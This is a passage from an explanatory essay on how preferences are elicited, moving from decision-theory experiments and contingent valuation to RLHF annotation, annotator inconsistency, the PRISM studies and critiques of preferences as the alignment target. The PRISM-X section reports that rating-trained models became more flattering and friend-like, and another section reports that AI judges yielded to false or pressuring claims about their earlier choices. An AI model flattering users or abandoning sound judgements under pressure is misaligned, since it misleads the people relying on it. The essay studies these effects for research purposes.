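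The 47% figure also combines results for very different axioms. People changed their choices after 78% of violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but after only 29% of violations of dominance, the rule that one should prefer a gamble with at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new study of the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They agree that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for independence and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

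Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure in ways that made it easier to reject an axiom. They left out the absurd opposites, which may have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". People reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not they had broken it. The gambles were also ones for which a thoughtful person might want to break the axiom, such as these two:

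| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble gives a 62% chance of at least €9, against 58% for the second, and both give a 20% chance of €30. Dominance therefore requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30, and may prefer to avoid that regret.

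Among the 237 participants, initial support for the study's four axioms ranged from about 40% to 83%. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with a roughly even split.

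Whether people revise the principle or their choices depends on the principle and on how the experimenter sets up the comparison. This is a small, measurable version of Loeb's problem. Both procedures are still useful because they show whether a person stands by a principle after seeing what it requires, which a single answer would have hidden. Herweg and colleagues had good reason to make rejection easier, because people who are shown only the attractions of a principle will tend to say they value it.

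Ruth's agent could use the same method by showing Ruth her stated weights alongside her choice of flat A. Ruth could then revise the weights, reconsider the flat or admit that she cannot reconcile them. The agent should give the reasons for both the weights and the choice, and should not describe the choice as a lapse from what Ruth "really" wants.

### Building a value in defensible steps

If people often have no exact value until somebody asks, an interviewer can try to help them form a good one. This is the aim of constructive elicitation, which its advocates developed largely for environmental policy, where people have to value things they have never bought.

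The standard method there is contingent valuation, a survey that asks what people would pay for some benefit, such as a cleaner river. It became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households, most of which would never visit that coast, how they would vote on a one-time tax to prevent another such spill, and estimated the public's loss at about $2.8 billion. A US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that such surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, but only under strict conditions. For example, interviewers should remind people of their limited budgets and of other places they could protect.

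Critics doubted that the answers measured the value of anything in particular. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. On average, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have been expressing concern about birds in general and choosing an amount that seemed suitable for a good cause.

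Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who in 1993 urged survey designers to think of themselves as architects, argue that the usual question demands too much at once. People have to work out what an unfamiliar change involves, decide how much each part matters and turn the result into money. They propose dividing this work into stages:

1. With experts and the people affected, the analyst settles which features matter and what range of outcomes is possible.
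2. People judge how good each outcome is on each feature.
3. They weigh the features against one another, including a cost in money.
4. The analyst calculates what the whole change is worth to them, varies the weights to see how much depends on each, and lets people reconsider.

The first stage resembles value-focused thinking, and the rest uses the weighted additive model. Suppose a plan would restore a river's salmon from 200 to 1,000 and make the water safe for swimming. A resident gives the gain in salmon a weight of 0.3, safe swimming 0.2, and a saving of $100 a year in tax 0.5. Each dollar then counts for 0.005, so the salmon are worth 0.3 ÷ 0.005 = $60 a year to her and the swimming $40. If she is shocked that her answers imply paying $100 a year, she and the analyst can look for the judgement she disagrees with, which they couldn't do if she had only written "$100" on a form.

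John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade extended the comparison with architecture in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999) by proposing a building code for preferences, which describes faults that can arise while people construct a value and offers guidelines for reducing them. A sound answer should depend on things that matter, such as the number of birds, and not on irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions. They found that ordinary contingent valuation and a newer variant each met some of the guidelines but not others, and suggested combining the two.

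### The interviewer's influence on the answer

Two careful interviewers could lead the same person to different values without either making an obvious mistake. The interviewer influences which features are considered, how wide their ranges are and when the interview stops. People may also defer to an interviewer who seems to know the subject.

Even the way an interviewer divides up the list can matter. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people give a feature more total weight when it is split into several parts. Suppose the river analyst splits "salmon" into "salmon for anglers" and "salmon for other wildlife", and the resident gives the two parts 40 points in total, up from 30 for the whole. If the saving of $100 still receives 50, the implied value of the salmon rises from $60 to $80, even though the resident has learned nothing new about the river.

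Defenders of the longer interview can reply that no alternative is neutral. A one-line question about willingness to pay also frames the issue, and it leaves less evidence of how people reached their answers. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the shorter survey, but it does not show that the interview uncovers what people would think without it. The interview's main advantage is that others can inspect the steps that led to each answer.

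They can also test how much the interviewer matters. A second interviewer could repeat the process with a different list, or start from the other side's arguments. If residents still value the salmon at near $60, the first interviewer had less influence on the figure. If the figure varies between $20 and $200, they should report the range. Asking again after a few weeks would show whether people still stand by their answers when nobody is guiding them. This would also be a fair response to Lawlor's worry.

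### What people say they would pay and what they pay

Even a well-constructed answer about what you would pay may be too high, because saying you would pay costs nothing. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) looked at 28 studies and found that hypothetical payments were a median of only 1.35 times actual ones. The typical exaggeration therefore seems moderate, but some very large ratios pulled their average up to about 2.6.

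Researchers have found ways to reduce the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor reported in 1999 that warning people about the tendency to exaggerate removed the gap in their experiments, though later studies had mixed results. Patricia Champ and colleagues (1997) asked people who said they would donate to an environmental project how certain they were. When the researchers counted only those who were very certain, the estimates came close to actual donations. These methods are an improvement only if real payments are the right standard.

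What people will pay is often the right thing to measure. If a city needs to know whether ticket sales will cover the cost of a new park, it should try to predict what people will spend. But people can donate less than they think a river is worth because they hope others will pay, distrust the charity or have no money to spare. A poor household and a rich one may care equally about the river and donate very different amounts.

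People may also want one thing as consumers and judge another to be right as citizens. The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many said they would go if Disney built the resort. Yet almost all thought the development was wrong. Buying lift tickets would have been evidence that they wanted to ski, but not that they approved of the resort.

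### Stated preferences compared with choices

Choices have the advantage of involving real options and consequences. Ruth had a reason to take the trade-off seriously when she signed a lease, but she had little to lose when she answered the agent. For forecasting which flats will sell, leases are usually more reliable than questionnaires.

But people choose only among the options they can get and remember to consider. A tenant who takes a basement because it is the only flat within her budget may still care about light. She may also choose out of habit, in a hurry or on false information, and her lease doesn't record why. By asking her, the agent can separate what she wants from what she can currently have. The agent can also ask about flats that nobody has built yet, and can ask before she commits to something that would be expensive to undo.

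A stated preference is therefore most useful as a proxy when a person's choices are missing, constrained or plainly mistaken, but it is often hardest to check in those cases. How far to trust it depends on how the person reached it. Ruth's first answer deserves some trust about commuting, which she knew well, but much less about exactly how much extra commuting time she would accept for a brighter flat. It would deserve more trust if she had seen the range of flats, heard the arguments against her view, and given much the same answer when someone else asked her a few weeks later.

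If a person's considered answer still conflicts with what she chooses, neither should automatically take precedence, because she may have chosen on false information or learned something when she saw the options. Sometimes there is no choice to compare with her answer. If she is asked how much she values the existence of salmon in a river she will never visit, none of her purchases can show this, so researchers can either ask her carefully or leave her view out.

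## Asking people for preferences in order to train AI systems

Companies that train AI systems learn what people want mostly by asking them to choose between options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, paid workers called annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The company uses these picks to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then adjusts the AI system so that its answers score higher.

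An annotator's pick is a choice, but it is much like a stated preference, because the annotator is answering a question somebody else wrote and usually doesn't have to live with the result.

### From picks to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

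Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability that an annotator picks A is one half, and it approaches 1 as rA increasingly exceeds rB. Training finds the scores that make the annotators' picks most probable.

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system how to choose a flat, and 80% of annotators would pick answer A over answer B. The formula implies a gap of ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39 between the two answers' scores. If 10% of the labels flip at random because people click the wrong button, the share favouring A becomes (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.74, and the inferred gap falls to ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26) = 1.05.

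The gap has shrunk by about a quarter, but A is still ahead. With enough labels, A will stay ahead as long as fewer than half of them flip. A company that knew the flip rate could calculate the true figure, since (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.80.

Systematic effects of the question are more harmful. Suppose annotators would favour A by a gap of 0.4, so that 60% would pick it, but the screen makes longer answers look more thorough, which adds 0.8 to the score of B, the longer answer. B now leads by 0.4, and only 40% pick A. A million more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. The company can't tell from the labels whether B's bonus comes from the screen or from quality, so it would have to vary the screen to find out.

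The way researchers ask for preferences can change what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple delivery game and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. People can judge a route by the points it collects, or by how far its moves fall short of the best available ones. Showing one of these figures beside each route shifted people's choices towards the routes it favoured, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to judge routes by one of these measures also shifted their choices, and rewording the question did so in some settings.

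The researchers present this training as a way to improve the data, because a reward model learns better when people judge in the way its formula assumes. Since they had taught everyone what each outcome was worth, they could say that the training changed only how people expressed their preferences. An annotator comparing two answers to someone in distress has no assigned point values to go by, so training may also change what the annotator wants. The same worry applies to interviewers in constructive elicitation.

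### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice, as the Swedish researchers had tested with faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some comparisons, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected.

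Of the 200 swaps, workers objected to 18, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Wu then traced what the justifications were about:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One person picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate. Such clear cases made up only about a fifth of the total. In another third, people did not object but gave reasons that fitted their original pick, so they apparently still knew some of what they had liked about it. The exact shares are uncertain because AI systems did most of the categorizing, with manual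 checks.

The finding that 91% of swaps went unreported is better evidence about annotators' justifications than about their picks. It is not an error rate for training data, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation and the company records the first pick, which may have been sound. Wu also points out that many companies collect only the pick, without a written justification, and that professional annotators often keep both answers in view. But a company that asks annotators to explain their picks, and treats a sensible explanation as proof of careful judgement, will approve many explanations of the wrong answer.

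Wu also flipped labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the results. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between scores for a very small model, and flipping about 33% halved it for a larger one. In the example of Ruth's question, the gap would halve at about 22%. But companies usually check a reward model by counting how many held-out pairs it ranks correctly, and flipping 10% of the labels reduced the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

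The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the small model's preference reversed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped labels were on the clearest pairs. Wording and layout presumably also influence people most on close pairs. Both models were far smaller than the ones companies use, and larger models may be less affected by wrong labels.

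Using AI systems as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models, none newer than 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when they could still see their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, one of the fifteen accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead reported their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

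### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Companies can also check whether annotators give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

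In the PRISM dataset, where people rated answers from AI systems, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) had inconsistent ratings. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) had inconsistent ratings.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the request, the answer and the AI system were all identical. They judged that in 25 the person probably had no preference to report. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 14 others as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreading, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

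These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of what anyone could plausibly care about, and cover only cases they selected for being inconsistent. A rating in PRISM may also depend on the other responses on the screen. A plain greeting could deserve a higher score beside three clumsy ones than beside three charming ones.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rephrased version at 0. About 17% of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. But this figure comes from only three pairs of requests, rated by 100 people.

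The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Random inconsistency would not push ratings in one direction like this. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates every request at 100, or very harmful, is perfectly consistent, so the scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6% is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the share that random removal would flip. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and they note that a consistency check misses people who misread the question in the same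 way every time.

Nothing in people's background, politics or personality predicted inconsistency well. A company therefore can't avoid inconsistency by hiring a different kind of annotator, and has to repeat some questions.

### Priorities stated before the answers appear

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also recorded what people said they wanted before they saw any answers, so they were in much the same position as Ruth when the agent first asked her. It surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI system's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on, and described in their own words how it should behave. They then held conversations in which up to four AI systems answered the same opening message, and rated each answer. After each conversation, they said why they had preferred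 their favourite.

The reasons people gave later closely matched how well they thought the answer had performed, but were only weakly related to the priorities they had stated at the start. Kirk and colleagues suggested that the conversation topic, the AI systems or the task design might explain this.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for a better explanation in 29,347 of the ratings by testing whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the quality. When they used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, stated priorities made almost no difference. The average effect was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

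When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each AI system, the effect was about ten times as large. People who cared relatively more about factual answers gave higher ratings to systems that other people found factual. The effect was still less than one point, but it did not appear when they paired each priority with the wrong quality.

Like humour in the dating studies, "factual" is partly a matter of impression. Longer answers seemed more factual to people, whether or not they were. The text measures were crude, so the first result may reflect those measures more than the participants' self-knowledge.

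Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature Kirk and colleagues measured. An answer that was one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, even though the researchers had instructed the AI systems to keep answers to about 50 words so that length wouldn't matter. Length was missing from people's stated preferences because the survey never asked about it, not because they forgot it, as people do when they leave light off a list of what they want in a flat.

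Some participants mentioned length in their comments. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. The relative priorities people had set with the sliders did not predict how much weight they gave length. A concrete request about something visible therefore seems to predict a person's ratings better than an abstract priority does. Chen and colleagues searched for these requests with a simple program that caught only about a fifth of them.

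People's stated priorities and comments helped little in predicting which answers they would prefer. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8% of new pairs of answers in the right order. Adding a person's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding their comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Improving the general model, without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. But people had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate anyone's weights well.

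### The same people two years later

In 2025, some of the same researchers invited participants back. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 of them compare four versions of an AI system without knowing which was which:

| Version | Picked after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
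| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

Models did worse with a description of the participant than without one, but this may not be strong evidence against using stated preferences. Some descriptions contained only facts such as age and occupation, while the fuller ones mixed participants' stated preferences with their earlier conversations and ratings. Models given a description also wrote the shortest answers, and most of their disadvantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The researchers used fairly small models and did not try to find the best way to write the descriptions, so a newer system might make better use of them.

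The participants also reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their preferences seem stable, given that many of them had started using AI every day since then, but this was an easy test because people in choice blindness studies often accept even false records of their opinions. Asking participants to write a new statement before showing them the old one would have been a harder test. Nearly half edited the old statement when they had the chance, though usually only a little.

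The versions trained on ratings also became more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings to answers with both traits, even after the researchers controlled for length. Participants may have wanted this, but a rating given within minutes can't show whether they would approve on reflection. For example, someone may enjoy agreement in each conversation and still not want an adviser who always agrees.

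### Asking for reasons and values

A company could instead ask people what principles an AI system should follow. In constitutional AI, the company writes such principles in a document called a constitution and uses them in training. One earlier method, inverse constitutional AI, infers the principles from people's choices, but the same choice can support several principles.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". In both answers, the AI politely says it doesn't understand, and annotators preferred the longer one. Their written reasons were about tone, as they found it dismissive that the AI asked the user to rephrase "in English" in the shorter answer. Their choice alone might have suggested that they wanted more detail.

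Bell and colleagues built a constitution from the reasons annotators had given for particular picks and the general statements PRISM participants had written before interacting with any AI system. An AI system rewrote these as principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group. People preferred this constitution to one inferred from picks alone.

The reasons for picks mostly concerned answering the question directly and helpfully, while the general statements more often mentioned fairness, tone and safety. Bell and colleagues explain that annotators rarely complain about dangers that an already well-behaved system doesn't show them. Similarly, a tenant who has only viewed heated flats might never mention heating. The reasons and the general statements came from different people doing different tasks, so comparing them can't show how the same person's answer would change. But the difference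 suggests that asking people only after they see the options would miss concerns that the options don't raise.

The reasons in this method explain choices already made, so some are probably confabulated. Bell and colleagues partly guard against this by keeping principles that also predict other choices. But a principle could pass that test because it describes what annotators reward, even if they would reject it on reflection.

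Another approach is to let an AI system conduct the interview. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had AI systems ask people open questions or show them borderline cases, on subjects such as which articles to recommend. The answers often predicted people's judgements better than instructions people had written unaided, and the questions raised considerations that people had not thought of. This is encouraging, because people leave a lot out of their own lists, but it also means that the AI system helps decide which considerations count.

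Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman took interviews further in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). Their method has three main steps:

1. An AI system asks a person how a chatbot should respond in a difficult case, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and what is important to pay attention to when responding.
2. It summarises the answer as a value, which the person can correct.
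3. Other participants see pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other, in that kind of case, would have become wiser.

The judgements in the third step link the values into a network called the moral graph. The values that most people consider wiser rank highest. In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank highest.

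Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to asking for considered values, because people judge which changes of mind would be improvements. It also avoids treating a value as a vote for one answer. But people can feel well represented without having said anything stable or true about themselves. They could accept a fluent interviewer's summary much as people accept a plausible objective on a master list. To test this, researchers could have a different AI system interview the same people a few weeks later and see whether it arrives at the same values.

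Later work has moved towards richer descriptions of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord et al., 2025) argues that neither rankings of options nor unstructured text represents values well enough, and applies the argument to institutions as well as AI systems.

### Stating criteria before comparing answers

Annotators who state their criteria before they see the answers can't invent those criteria to suit their picks. Wu recommends this kind of procedure, and Chen and colleagues propose an experiment on it. No experiment seems to have compared annotators who state criteria or reasons first with annotators who don't. PRISM doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone in it stated priorities first.

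Studies of early commitment outside AI suggest that asking annotators to write down their criteria before they see the responses could improve or worsen their judgments. An annotator who wrote "accurate, clear, well organised" might judge more evenly, but might also reward numbered lists and overlook a subtly patronising tone.

A good experiment would randomly assign annotators to state concrete criteria, abstract criteria or no criteria before seeing the answers. It should measure more than agreement between annotators, since a shared list of criteria could make people agree simply by directing them all to the same features. It would be more useful to measure whether people make the same picks weeks later, whether their criteria predict their picks on new requests, and whether they still endorse a pick after seeing the best case for the other answer.

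### Whose judgement is the label?

How much a poor justification matters depends on why the company consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, their judgements help establish some fact, such as whether an answer is false or a community would find it offensive. Under authority, annotators, as a representative sample of the public, have standing to help decide how the system should behave.

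An annotator's reasons matter least when the job is to extend the designers' own preferences to more cases. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning an early model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If an annotator picks the answer the designers would have picked, a confabulated reason does little immediate harm, but it may later lead the annotator to apply the wrong rule to a new kind of case. The designers can find such mistakes by checking the annotator's labels against their own.

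A poor reason does more damage when labels are used as evidence about facts. If an annotator calls an answer accurate because it is long, her label is weak evidence of accuracy, even if she sincerely cites the answer's facts. Annotators' stated reasons should therefore be what actually caused their judgments. Their mistakes should also have different causes, since a thousand people who all mistake length for accuracy provide little more evidence than one.

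When the goal is to learn what a community thinks, annotators don't need good reasons for their answers. A survey of public opinion should include people who can't defend their opinions, but it should avoid counting answers from people who have no opinion, or answers that depend on how the question happened to be worded.

If annotators have the authority to decide how a system should behave, their votes count even when they explain them badly. Coyne compares the annotators to a small legislature, whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree. A swap like Wu's would then be like altering a ballot, even if the voter fluently defended the result. A loaded question would also be a serious fault, because it would let the designers make a decision they claimed to have left to the annotators. Reasons still matter, though, because voters who will impose a rule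 on others may owe them some justification.

The same distinction affects how to treat inconsistent annotators. A company that wants evidence about facts can reasonably give them less weight if more consistent annotators are also more accurate. But if the annotators are supposed to represent the public, removing them takes away their say, and whoever chose the filter would have decided the 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped. Improving the question and asking those people again would be fairer.

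Coyne finds that companies often mix the roles without saying so, and recommends choosing a role separately for each aspect of an answer. For example, experts might judge whether medical advice is correct, while a representative group decides how frank it should be. Coyne also warns that a company could avoid responsibility for what its system does by claiming to defer to the public while keeping control.

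### The case against preferences as the target

Better questions would not satisfy critics who think preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to the view that preferences adequately represent human values, and that an AI system is therefore aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or some combination of everybody's.

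They argue that preferences leave out the content of values. Suppose two annotators pick the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is flattering. Their labels are identical, even though they want different things from the next answer. A reward model trained on the labels alone cannot distinguish honesty from flattery until a case comes up where the honest answer and the flattering one differ.

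They also argue that people can't always place their values on a single scale. An annotator may find one answer kinder and the other more honest, and have no view about which is better overall. If such annotators split evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if everyone thought them equally good. But people who think two answers are equally good should prefer whichever one is slightly improved, whereas someone torn between kindness and honesty may still be torn after a spelling mistake in the kinder answer is corrected.

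Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. We judge doctors and letting agents partly by the standards of their roles. Ruth's letting agent, for example, shouldn't lie about the damp, even if a landlord would prefer it.

Wu presents choice blindness as support for this kind of critique, but the two problems are different. Unstable answers are a reason to measure preferences more carefully, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections would apply even if every annotator gave the same answer each time and knew why.

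One reply to the complaint that preferences leave out values is to define preferences more broadly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word for everything a person might care about, including what happens far in the future. Under this definition, honesty and kindness are things people can prefer, and the problem is trying to learn such broad preferences from choices between two answers. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't show that a person's values always produce a ranking.

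A defender of preferences can also object that someone will have to ask people which standards they could agree on. People will probably have to answer before they have seen how an AI system behaves under each standard, so their answers would have the same weaknesses as other preferences stated in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people have to defend a shared standard to one another and can revise it when it works badly, whereas an annotator's choice goes into the reward model without anyone having to defend it.
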